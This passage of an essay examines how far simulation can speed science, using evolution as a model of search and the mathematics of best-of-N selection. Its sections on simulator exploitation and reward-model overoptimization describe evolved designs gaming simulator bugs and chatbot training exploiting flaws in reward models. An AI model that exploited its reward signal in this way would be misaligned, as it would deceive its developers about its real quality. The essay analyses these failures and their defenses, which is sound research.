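Amodei has since become more hopeful about simulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he writes that AI simulation or analysis may soon take over many steps of drug testing that used to require slow experiments. He lists predicting how a drug moves through the body, whether it is toxic and what dose is right, as well as computing comparison groups so that trials can recruit fewer patients. Drugs typically spend seven to eight years in trials and approval, so saving time here would matter a great deal. But these are proposals for what regulators should prepare to accept, and he doesn't give evidence that the methods are accurate enough yet.

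Amodei also repeated in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His 2024 forecast counted from the arrival of powerful AI, which his June essay still put a year or two away, so the September version is slightly more ambitious. According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026), he also told investors before Anthropic's stock-market listing that four diseases could stop being major unsolved problems in under ten years.

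The results so far are modest. In August, Amodei wrote that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world. *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* (2026), a Transformer article that quotes him, reports that no drug labeled as AI-discovered had reached the market. It argues that a computer cannot simulate the course of a disease that nobody has fully recorded in a living body. Biologists who want to know why a tumor stopped responding to a drug can take a sample, but measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so they can't watch the same cells evolve. Cells in a dish are easier to watch but don't reproduce most of what happens in a patient.

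Amodei and his critics disagree most directly about clinical trials. He says that much of their slowness comes from testing drugs that barely work, and that COVID vaccines, which worked very well, won approval in nine months. Transformer cites the scientist Ruxandra Teslo, who objects that proving a drug works takes just as long even if the drug is more likely to work. Both have a point. A trial of a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients. But a trial that tests whether patients stay free of cancer for five years must last at least five years. AI might shorten such trials by finding a biological marker that predicts the outcome early, but researchers would have to check the marker against trials that had run their full course.

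### Fields that fit inside a computer

*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) gives a reason why experiment should limit progress more in some fields than in others. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, asks what would hold science back if machines did all its reasoning better and more cheaply than people. Very little would in mathematics and parts of computer science, because a computer can both propose an answer and check it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model that it had given about 4,000 open problems. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by its ChatGPT Pro service. AI has gone well past the frontier of human knowledge in mathematics, where it can test its own ideas, although Lee had expected it to level off near human ability on many tasks once it reached that frontier.

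Other sciences need telescopes, accelerators or samples of a rare material, and more reasoning doesn't increase the supply of these. DeBardeleben accepts that capable machines would choose experiments better and analyze them faster, but notes that "an unmade measurement is unavailable to a model." Simulation makes the remaining experiments more valuable, because a laboratory can use its limited hours to test the best candidates, and each new measurement shows where researchers can trust the simulator. Robots can speed up these experiments, mainly in fields with standard samples and procedures.

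In *The Eon of Simulation*, Hong (2026) conjectures that the effect of self-improving AI systems on the world depends on how efficiently a simulation runs and how well its solutions transfer to reality. These correspond roughly to throughput and validity. In Hong's view, text did well on both because computers can process it quickly and people have written down much of what they know. No simulation of the physical world does as well yet. Video, for instance, is plentiful but mostly shows what people find interesting.

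Hong treats the real world as a simulator with perfect transfer but very low efficiency, since real trials are slow, expensive and often impossible to undo. This comparison is useful, but it makes physical tests look better than they are, because they often rely on models too. A mouse is a model of a patient, and a wing in a wind tunnel is a model of a full-sized one. Designers who switch from a simulator to a laboratory may therefore work much more slowly for only some gain in accuracy.

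On this account, progress would come in many small jumps, one each time a simulation of a narrow task becomes fast or accurate enough to be useful. Hong offers no measurements, so readers can't tell from the essay which fields are close to a jump.

### Questions of fact

Much of this disagreement is empirical. Hong attributes the slowness of evolution to the slowness of the physical world. If that is right, fast simulation removes the main obstacle, but evolution may have been slow for other reasons, such as that mutations occur regardless of what the organism needs. Feist's critics assume that an approximate simulator can be accurate enough to search in, but neither they nor Feist says how accurate it has to be, or how much computing and laboratory work that accuracy would take for a new material or drug.

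Engineers have simulated aircraft, cars and chips for decades, so past projects offer a test of Drexler's view. If he is right, engineers should now build far fewer prototypes and finish sooner. AI researchers have also trained many systems in simulation and then used them elsewhere, which bears on the dispute between Reed and Forethought. It may be hardest to establish what share of a whole project consists of trials that a computer could take over. Amodei's forecast and the slower one on Marginal Revolution differ largely because they rest on different estimates of that share.

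## Why biological evolution is slow, and which causes simulation removes

Life began more than three and a half billion years ago, and for most of the time since, all of it was single-celled. Hong blames slow physical tests, which are only part of the explanation. Some of the other causes would slow a search inside a computer just as much.

### Evolution as a search

Evolution searches among genomes. Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes produce the candidates, and each candidate's score is the number of offspring its carrier leaves. Testing a candidate therefore takes as long as the organism needs to grow up and reproduce, which is about 20 minutes for a bacterium in ideal conditions and 20 years or more for a person.

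Variation also arises regardless of what the organism needs. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that a mutation keeps occurring even if it has always killed its carriers, and that natural selection makes no use of similarities between the effects of different mutations. An engineer can use past failures to avoid similar designs.

Every ancestor of a living animal also had to survive long enough to reproduce, so evolution can rarely reach a better design by way of much worse ones. A population can get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse. In the human eye, for example, the nerve fibers run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they exit. In an octopus's eye, the fibers run behind those cells, so there is no blind spot. An engineer could rearrange the human eye this way directly, but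 evolution would have to get there through a long series of working eyes.

### How much information selection passes on

Selection may also pass on very little information. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If half of all offspring survive, one offspring's survival gives at most one bit about which genes are good. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, a post by Yudkowsky, uses the example of two parents who have 16 children, two of whom survive. Cutting 16 to 2 takes three halvings, so the limit is three bits. By this reasoning, the limit is only about 19 bits even for a fish that lays a million eggs, and many of the young fish die from bad luck, which carries no information about genes.

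At one bit per generation, the roughly six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees would have added about 240,000 bits, or 30 kilobytes, which is less than the size of a small photo file.

In a model by the physicist David MacKay, a population that varies only by mutation gains roughly one bit of information per generation, while one that reproduces sexually, recombining its parents' genes, can gain on the order of the square root of the number of genes in bits. Suppose there are 10,000 genes, each with a good and a bad form that are equally common. Individuals have 5,000 good forms on average, with a standard deviation of 50 due to chance. The better half of the population has about 40 more good forms than average. If only they breed, the next generation averages about 5,040, and recombination spreads it out again for the next round of selection.

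In MacKay's model, each gene adds to fitness separately. If genes instead help only in particular combinations, recombination can break up a good combination as easily as it creates one.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit. They measure information by how far selection shifts the likely make-up of a population from what chance alone would produce. The gain in a generation is at most *kNC*, where *N* is the number of individuals and *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction or 2 if selection acts on both parents. *C* measures how much fitness varies:

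*C* = Σ *x*·*w*·log₂ *w*

The sum runs over all genotypes, *x* is the share of the population with a given genotype, and *w* is that genotype's fitness divided by the average. If half the population has no offspring and the other half has twice the average, *C* is ½ × 2 × log₂ 2, which is one bit. This is the same bit as before, but the limit multiplies it by the population size, so a million asexual organisms could in principle gain a million bits in a generation.

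Populations approach this limit only when selection acts weakly on each gene. When selection on a single gene is as strong as possible, the gain falls to one bit for each bit of *C*. Hledík and colleagues say this is why earlier calculations, which left out chance, gave much stricter limits. One bit per generation therefore describes some simple cases fairly well, but it isn't a general law. The lack of information may explain less of evolution's slowness than people often suppose.

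Natural selection also provides poor information because an animal's death doesn't show which gene was at fault. The Wrights, by contrast, measured each wing's lift at a range of angles in their wind tunnel, so they could see where a bad wing went wrong.

### Bacteria in flasks

The huge number of organisms alive at once makes up for much of this. Shulman and Bostrom cite estimates of 4 to 6 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar cells alive today, along with 10¹⁹ insects. A laptop running NeuralFoil at its top speed of 100,000 shapes a second would need more than 20 million times the age of the universe to score 10³⁰ shapes. Evolution also has no sim-to-real gap, because every organism faces real weather, parasites and chemistry.

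Biologists can watch this kind of search directly. In the late 1980s Richard Lenski put the same strain of the bacterium *E. coli* into 12 flasks and began the longest-running experiment of its kind. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to a fresh flask with a little glucose, and the bacteria double six or seven times before the food runs out. *Bacterial evolution during human infection* (2021) reports a total of more than 75,000 generations, which would take humans nearly two million years.

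According to *Microbial Experimental Evolution* (2019), the bacteria were still adapting after 61,500 generations, though a biologist 20 years earlier might have predicted that they would reach their best possible fitness within a few thousand.

The best-known change took much longer to appear. The flasks also contain citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. Leiby, Harcombe and Marx (2012) report in *Multiple long-term, experimentally-evolved populations of Escherichia coli acquire dependence upon citrate* that one lineage gained this ability after 31,000 generations. That was about 15 years into the experiment, when each flask had produced roughly three trillion cells. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) note in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that none of the other 11 populations had done so after 30 years. They attribute the success partly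 to a lineage that kept the potential to use citrate until competition from other improvements had eased.

How hard it is for *E. coli* to evolve citrate use depends on the experimental conditions. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, dispute the usual view that citrate use in Lenski's experiment was a rare accident that depended on a particular history. In earlier work, they and a colleague grew *E. coli* with citrate as the main food, so any cell able to use it had a large advantage. Citrate users evolved repeatedly, in as few as 12 generations. Both experiments used real bacteria and blind mutations, so neither simulation nor better proposals can explain the difference. Much of the delay in Lenski's flasks arose because nobody was selecting for citrate use.

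### Programs that evolve

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) ran a similar experiment inside a computer in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*. They used Avida, a system in which short programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. A program earned extra time if it could perform any of nine logic functions. The hardest, called EQU, compares two strings of binary digits and reports where they match. The shortest known version took 19 instructions, so a program was very unlikely to evolve it in one step.

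EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. The first program that could perform it usually differed from its parent by only one or two mutations, but it relied on parts that had evolved earlier for simpler functions. The populations took different routes, and no particular intermediate function was essential. Some of the mutations leading to EQU were harmful when they first appeared.

The researchers then ran another 50 populations in which only EQU earned a reward, and it evolved in none of them. The computer was just as fast and mutations were just as random in both experiments, so the whole difference came from rewarding partial progress. Simulation let the researchers run many generations in a short time, but this didn't help when programs scored no higher for getting closer to EQU.

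*Biological Evolution and Information Acquisition* (Potter, 2026) describes a related simulation by the economist Brian Arthur. The simulation started with basic components of digital circuits, such as NAND gates, and combined them at random. Useful circuits became parts for later ones, and the simulation eventually produced a circuit that adds four-bit numbers. Reusing parts that work greatly reduces the number of combinations a search has to try. This resembles Drexler's advice to build from well-understood modules, although Arthur's program had no understanding of the modules it used.

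### Learning within a lifetime

A search can also gain information from faster trials within each slow one. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) demonstrated this with a deliberately extreme example. An organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and the network is useless unless all 20 are set correctly. Only one of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible settings works. An organism with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none, so selection cannot favor partial progress and evolution is reduced to random search.

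Hinton and Nowlan then let the organisms learn some of the settings. Each of the 20 genes came in three forms: 1 for a connection that is present, 0 for one that is absent, and ? for a switch that the organism can set during its life. An organism tried random settings of its switches until it found the good network, and then kept those settings. The simulation had 1,000 organisms with 1,000 trials each, and about half of all genes were switches at the start. The sooner an organism succeeded, the more offspring it was likely to have.

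In an organism with ten fixed genes and ten switches, the chance that all ten fixed genes are right is one in 1,024. If they are, 1,000 random trials have a 62% chance of finding the one good setting of the switches out of 1,024. The organism's overall chance of success is therefore about one in 1,640, compared with one in 1,048,576 for an organism with 20 randomly fixed genes. The 1,000 learning trials are equivalent to about 640 additional organisms, which fits Hinton and Nowlan's claim that a learning trial can help almost as much as producing a whole new organism.

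With learning, selection can favor organisms whose genes are only partly correct. An organism that inherits one more correct fixed gene has half as many settings to search, so it tends to succeed sooner and have more offspring. Correct genes therefore spread, and wrong ones die out. Some switches remain, because an organism with only three of them needs about eight trials and gains little from fixing another. What an organism learns never changes its genes, so its children have to learn it again. Even so, the population found the good network after far fewer than a million organisms, while the same search without learning never solved the problem.

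Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, explains that learning makes part of a set of genes useful when the set would otherwise be useless until complete. Rewarding simpler functions in Avida had much the same effect. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, object that Hinton and Nowlan showed only that evolution readily favors the ability to learn, not that learned behavior becomes innate. But in Fontanari and Santos's own simulations, learning could still make the behavior far more likely to become innate.

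The example has two limits that matter for simulation. Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge that learning helps only if the space is hard to search without it. If evolution already has a smooth path to follow, learning adds little. The organism must also be able to recognize the good network when it finds it. In a simulator, the equivalent is a valid score.

Popper's remark that our theories can suffer in our stead applies the same principle to human thought. The psychologist Donald Campbell developed this principle into a general account of knowledge, in which organisms gain substitutes for trials that are dangerous or take a lot of time or energy. Sight, for example, lets an animal detect a cliff without walking off it. Campbell called such substitutes vicarious selectors, and a simulator is a modern example.

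Campbell also stressed that earlier trials shape the substitutes. Our taste for sweetness evolved because sweet foods usually contained energy, so tasting food was a quicker test than waiting to see whether it kept you alive. The test fails for saccharin, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. A simulator likewise depends on the measurements that went into it and can mislead in cases they didn't cover. *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization* (Krakauer, 2011) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. The paper argues that learning can overcome the limit on how fast information enters the genome, but that neither genes nor learned behavior can become more complex than the environment that selects them.

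Most of what animals learn is lost when they die, but people can pass on what they learn. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* roughly estimates the effect. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in the time evolution takes to make one. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. The exact factor means little, because the estimate treats one adjustment of a brain as equal to one generation of selection, which nobody has shown. But the reasoning explains well why technology changed so much in the last 10,000 years while the human body changed so little. It also shows that a search can become much faster without a computer if what is learned from each trial is kept.

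### The cost of running evolution again

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to repeat the evolution of intelligence. They gave each of the world's 10¹⁹ insects the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, which makes 10²⁴ neurons, and multiplied by ten to cover all other animals. They then asked what it would take to simulate that many neurons for a billion years, roughly the age of nervous systems, in one year of computing. The answer ranged from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the model of each neuron was. (The figures they give for simple neuron models actually imply a low end nearer 10³⁴.)

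In a 2020 report that used biology to forecast AI, Ajeya Cotra estimated evolution's total computation at about 10⁴¹ operations. A million modern AI chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would together perform 10²¹ a second, so they would need about three trillion years to reach Cotra's total.

A programmer could avoid much of this work. Shulman and Bostrom note that evolution was not a directed search for intelligence, and that much of selection acted on other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. They say that, for all anyone knows, avoiding this work could reduce the computing needed by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵. Dividing Cotra's figure by 10¹⁰ would leave about 300 years of computing, and dividing it by 10²⁵ would leave a hundred-thousandth of a second. This range is too wide to show whether the project is feasible.

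The search could also require more computation than these figures, since they cover only the neurons. Animals evolved in a physical environment, which a programmer would have to simulate. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the simulation would need to be very realistic, and think that an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning might work better than a copy of nature. They also warn that intelligence may have evolved on Earth only by luck. Even if it evolved on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who asked about it would live on such a planet. If it was luck, simulating Earth's history once might not produce intelligence.

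Another objection is that designers don't need to repeat evolution at all. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* points out that the Wrights did not breed flying machines. They borrowed ideas from soaring birds, studied how wings work, and tested their ideas. The post argues that automated search is best for things that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to design, such as a program that recognizes trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and rest on fairly simple principles, so people have usually designed them by hand and used search to fill in the details.

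This is a strong objection to forecasting from the amount of search evolution needed. An engineer who understands lift can ignore nearly all of the shapes that evolution would have to try. But designers of many drugs and materials lack this kind of understanding, so they may have to search much more blindly.

### What a simulator changes

Simulation most directly addresses one cause of evolution's slowness, the length of each trial. A program doesn't have to wait for an animal to grow up, although some simulations require so much computation that they run slower than the events they describe.

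Moving a search into a computer removes blind variation only when the program can also calculate which changes would help. Avida, for example, runs in a computer but still relies on blind variation. Suppose a design has a billion adjustable numbers. Changing each one separately to see its effect would take a billion runs. For many models, an algorithm called backpropagation can calculate all the effects at once with about as much computation as a few runs, and few physical tests offer anything similar. Engineers train neural networks this way, which is a large part of why training one takes far fewer trials than evolution.

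A simulator can also build on intermediate designs that would not survive in the real world. For example, a program can store an aircraft design that would crash, change it, and continue from there. It can also report how a design failed, which gives the search far more information than the single bit of whether it failed. But people still have to choose what counts as progress. Simulating Hinton and Nowlan's problem faster would not help a search that got the same score for 19 correct connections as for none.

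Designers who use simulation give up evolution's most valuable advantage, which is that it tests organisms in the real world. A simulated organism that would drown in real water may thrive if the program models water incorrectly. Designers can recover some of that advantage by learning from what evolution has already tested, as protein models do when they train on the sequences of living things. For anything evolution never tried, they have to find out how accurate the simulator is, and how much its errors matter once a search begins to favor designs that exploit them.

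## How accurate a simulator must be for search to pay

Speed can make up for a simulator's inaccuracy only to a limited extent. In the simplest mathematical model of search, doubling a simulator's validity doubles the benefit of using it, while doubling the number of candidates adds only a little.

### The best of N candidates

Suppose a designer draws *N* candidates at random, scores all of them in a simulator and builds the one with the highest score. Let *S* be a candidate's simulated score and *R* its real performance, each measured in standard deviations from the average. If the two are jointly normal (they follow a two-dimensional bell curve) with correlation ρ, then

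*R* = ρ*S* + √(1 − ρ²) × *Z*

Here *Z* stands for everything that affects real performance but not the score. It averages zero and is independent of *S*, so choosing a high *S* does nothing to it. The winner's expected real performance is therefore

ρ × *m*(*N*)

where *m*(*N*) is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution.

*m*(*N*) has no simple formula, but computers can calculate it. It is 2.51 for 100 candidates, according to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, give 3.85 for 10,000, 4.86 for a million and 6.09 for a billion. It grows roughly as √(2 ln *N*), but that formula gives somewhat high values (4.29 instead of 3.85 for 10,000 candidates), and DasGupta and colleagues advise against using it unless *N* is enormous.

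Multiplying by ρ gives the expected gain over an average candidate:

| Candidates | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.77 | 1.93 | 3.08 | 3.85 |
| 1 million | 0.97 | 2.43 | 3.89 | 4.86 |
| 1 billion | 1.22 | 3.05 | 4.87 | 6.09 |

With 100 candidates and a validity of 0.8, the gain is 2.01, which is larger than the gain from 10,000 candidates at a validity of 0.5. The less accurate simulator would need about 19,000 candidates to match it, so the improvement in validity here is equivalent to a 190-fold increase in throughput. A large enough increase in throughput can still make up for the lower validity, since a million candidates at 0.5 give a gain of 2.43.

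The same formula can compare simulation with physical testing. If physical tests are perfectly accurate, using them to pick the best of ten candidates gives an expected gain of 1.54. Matching that takes 23 simulated candidates at a validity of 0.8, between 500 and 600 at 0.5, about 4 million at 0.3 and about 80 trillion at 0.2. At NeuralFoil's top speed, simulating 4 million candidates would take 40 seconds and simulating 80 trillion would take 25 years. A designer who builds the simulator's top-ranked candidate without further testing therefore needs a validity of at least about 0.3 to beat even ten accurate physical tests.

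### Drug screening

In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) used a similar model to explain why drug research became less productive even as its tools improved enormously. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research halved about every nine years. Yet in the 1980s and 1990s, for example, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold.

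In their model, every candidate has a test score and a true value as a medicine, and the two are jointly normal. The company keeps candidates that score above a threshold. A higher threshold means testing more candidates for each one kept, so it also represents throughput. Scannell and Bosley calculated what share of the kept candidates would work if one candidate in 100 was good enough, and if only one in 100,000 was. Over much of the range they examined, raising ρ by 0.1 increased that share more than testing ten times as many candidates did. At very low validity, even raising throughput by several orders of magnitude hardly helped.

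They also looked at tests used in sequence. Suppose one candidate in ten is good and each test passes the top tenth. With a single test of validity 0.9, the company screens 14 candidates for each good one it finds. With two tests at 0.7 it screens 33, and with three at 0.6 it screens 70. The single accurate test also rejects fewer good candidates and passes a smaller share of bad ones.

Scannell and Bosley suspect that the drug industry has used up its best tests. An animal or cell model that predicts human results well soon leads to good treatments, and researchers then move on to diseases whose models are worse. This is plausible, but the mathematics shows only that a small fall in validity could have cancelled the gains in speed. It doesn't show that it did. Nobody can measure the validity of these tests precisely, because that would mean giving many untried drugs to people. Scannell and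 Bosley therefore suggest building standard collections of drugs with known effects and using them to compare tests.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. This happens because an option is more likely to rank first if its error is favorable.

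Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. If the true values are one unit apart, the best option gets the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment falls to 0.54. If they are two units apart, it is 0.21. Smith and Winkler's original paper gave much lower figures for these last two cases, 0.22 and 0.05, because of an error in their simulation. They corrected the figures in 2007 after a reader noticed the mistake.

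The gap between estimated and real gain grows with the amount of search. If a simulator's estimates are unbiased but have a validity of 0.5, the best of 100 candidates will have an estimated gain of 5.0 and a real gain of 1.25. For the best of a million, the figures are 9.7 and 2.4. The real gain is a quarter of the estimate in both cases because, under these assumptions, the ratio is the square of the validity, ρ².

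The standard remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average by that ratio. This corrects the forecast, but it can change which design ranks first only if some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose an unusual design has an estimated gain of 4, of which experience suggests a quarter is real, and a conventional design has an estimated gain of 2, of which 80% is real. The conventional design is better, with an expected gain of 1.6 against 1.

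The optimizer's curse is not a reason to search less, because in this example the best of a million designs is still better than the best of 100, though by less than the simulator predicts. Overoptimization is more serious because it can make the chosen design worse as the search continues.

### Designs that exploit the simulator

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who evolve designs inside computers. In one, Karl Sims was evolving virtual swimming creatures. His program used a simple method to calculate motion, which worked at normal speeds but accumulated errors when something moved very fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, and the errors gave them extra energy that drove them through the water at impossible speeds.

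In another case, Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. Almost at once, the program produced solutions with nearly perfect scores. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed and came out as zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the plane or the pilot.

William Punch and a group of physicists looked for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using a model of the forces between atoms that the physicists had checked carefully. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected the model, but the next search found an arrangement that broke a different physical law, and they gave up on the collaboration.

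Lehman and colleagues chose the best stories from 90 that researchers sent in, so the collection doesn't show how often this happens. A normal model can miss the problem because it assumes that errors are about equally large for every candidate, whereas these simulators were fairly accurate for ordinary designs and very wrong for a few strange ones.

A rare simulator bug can erase the gain from a large search. Suppose a simulator has a validity of 0.8, but one candidate in 10,000 triggers a bug that gives it a score of 20 even though its real performance is only average. The validity over all candidates is still 0.78, so an ordinary accuracy check would probably miss the bug. The best of 100 candidates has an expected real gain of 1.99, almost the same as without the bug. With 1,000 candidates the gain rises to 2.35. With 10,000 it falls to 1.13, because there is a 63% chance that at least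 one candidate triggers the bug and is selected. With 100,000 the gain is practically zero.

### Measured curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this kind of rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They studied reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Developers use these predictions to train chatbots, so a reward model does the same job as a simulator. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, had a language model write up to 60,000 answers to a prompt, and used a small reward model to pick the best.

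As the number of answers rose, the winner's true score went up at first and then came down. It closely followed the formula

true gain = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* measures the amount of search and is roughly √(ln *N* − 1) for large *N*. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The first part, α*d*, grows in much the same way as the gain in the normal model. The second part, β*d*², grows faster and eventually outweighs it. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, the gain would peak at about 150 answers and be back to zero at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

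They proved that independent, normally distributed errors could not produce such a fall. Their main explanation is that an intensive search finds answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data also reduced the problem.

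*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports similar behavior when developers train a language model directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much search a given amount of data can support. They proved that the gain can't exceed a limit proportional to

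√(min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)})

*K* is the amount of search (the square of Gao and colleagues' *d*), *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data, and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* passes the second term, only more data can raise the limit, and it does so slowly. If *p* is 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by about 40%. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the highest true gain grew as the square root of the logarithm of *M*, as predicted, although for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted almost as well.

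The proof assumes that measuring one candidate gives no information about the quality of any other. This makes it too pessimistic for many engineering simulators, since the same laws of airflow apply to every wing. It applies better to models that learn from data and have little physics built in.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that the benefit of selecting designs by their simulated scores depends on how common very large errors in those scores are. Suppose the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve, while real quality is not heavy-tailed and is independent of the errors. As the designer demands higher and higher scores, the average real quality of the designs that pass falls back to that of a random candidate, because almost every extreme score comes from an extreme error. If very large errors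 are rare enough, however, average real quality keeps rising for as long as better designs exist.

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models and found mostly bell-shaped scores, which suggests that the models' errors are not heavy-tailed. The favorable result also requires errors to be independent of quality, and they point out that real errors probably are not. Bugs like the one in Feldt's simulator can produce errors of almost any size, so an engineer can't assume that large errors are rare.

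### Making the search more robust

One defense is to require a design to work in several simulators. A twitching swimmer would probably fail in a simulator that calculated motion more accurately. Engineers can also vary quantities they are unsure of, such as friction. Many researchers do this when they train robots in simulation.

Averaging simulators helps less when they make the same mistakes. If four simulators each have a validity of 0.5, their average has a validity of 0.76 when their errors are independent, but only 0.54 when their scores correlate at 0.8 with each other. Scannell and Bosley found that adding a second test can make decisions worse if it agrees closely with the first but poorly with reality. Agreement between simulators is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

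A second defense is to lower the scores of designs for which the simulator's predictions are uncertain. NeuralFoil's confidence value could serve this purpose. Aouad and colleagues mention both this method and combining several reward models as ways to reduce overoptimization. But a simulator can be wrong without indicating any uncertainty, as when Feldt's could not detect that a force of zero was a mistake.

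Designers can also reject implausibly high scores. In the example with the bug, discarding every score above 6 would remove all the false winners and almost no real ones. Kwa and colleagues similarly note that capping scores prevents the worst outcome in their model. Such limits are less useful against bugs that produce plausible scores.

Safety margins help too, but they have to cover the error in the design that the search picks, which is usually much larger than the error in a typical design. If strength calculations have random errors of about 10%, a 50% margin is ample for a single bracket that must hold 100 kilograms. But if an engineer picks the strongest-looking of a million equally strong designs, its calculated strength will on average be 49% too high. A winner with a calculated strength of 150 kilograms will actually hold about 101, and roughly one time in four it will hold less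 than 100.

### Testing a shortlist

The most effective defense against simulator error is to use the simulator to choose a shortlist, then choose from it by physical testing. Suppose a designer scores 10,000 candidates in a simulator with a validity of 0.5, builds the top 100 and keeps the one that performs best. If the physical tests are accurate, the expected gain is about 3.5. Building only the top-scoring candidate, without testing, would give 1.93, and testing 100 candidates chosen at random would give 2.51. Testing all 10,000 would give 3.85, so the shortlist gets more than 90% of the possible gain with 1% of the physical tests.

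A shortlist also makes validity less important. With a validity of 0.2, the same procedure still gives a gain of about 3.0, and with 0.8 it gives about 3.8. So a simulator far too inaccurate for choosing the final design can still be worth using if physical tests are cheap enough to run on 100 candidates. When each test is a clinical trial, the shortlist may include only one or two drugs, and validity again matters a great deal.

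Chemists already search this way. *Breakthroughs in Medicinal Chemistry* describes how Lyu and collaborators docked 170 million molecules against two proteins, calculating how well each molecule would fit. They made and tested 44 molecules for one protein and 549 for the other, and found best-in-class molecules for both. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compares searches of 7 million and 2.6 billion molecules for a single target. The larger search found more potent molecules, and a higher share of its top-scoring candidates worked in the laboratory. This is what the normal model predicts, although the researchers tested only 34 molecules from the smaller search.

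Designers can also use mixed-accuracy search, which puts several filters in a row, starting with the fastest and least accurate. In *Rapid traversal of vast chemical space using machine learning-guided docking screens*, researchers docked a million random molecules and trained a program on the results. The program then predicted which molecules in a much larger collection were worth docking.

*Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* describes a program that uses chemical similarity to decide which molecules to dock next. Out of 13.2 billion molecules, the program found half of those that docking would have rated highly, and it docked only about 4 million to do so. Finding 92% of them took about 17 times as much docking. These figures measure only agreement with docking, which can be wrong. In laboratory tests, a higher share of the molecules worked when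 the researchers stopped the search early, perhaps because the search reaches large families of similar molecules first and these are more promising.

Physical tests can also reveal what is wrong with the simulator, which matters because a shortlist alone does not always stop overoptimization. In the example with the bug, about 100 of a million candidates would trigger it, enough to fill a shortlist of 100. But after the first few failed tests, an engineer could look for the cause, correct the program and search again. Sims did this, and his creatures then evolved realistic ways of swimming. The process isn't always quick, since Punch's physicists found a new flaw after each correction.

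Gao and colleagues estimated how much such corrections help when developers train a language model step by step against a reward model. If the developers retrain the reward model at regular intervals, dividing the training into *k* equal stages, the final true score would rise by β*d* ln *k*. Because this gain grows with the logarithm of *k*, each further round of new data would add less than the one before. The estimate depends on simplifying assumptions that they didn't test.

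### Searches that build on earlier results

The best-of-N formula assumes that every candidate is an independent random draw. Most real searches modify their best designs and test the new versions, which can lead to much better results than independent draws.

MacKay's model of evolution with 10,000 genes illustrates the difference. The best of a billion random genomes has about 5,305 genes in their good form, compared with an average of 5,000. Breeding from the better half of a population adds about 40 per generation, so the population's average passes 5,305 after eight generations, which takes about 8,000 trials with 1,000 organisms per generation.

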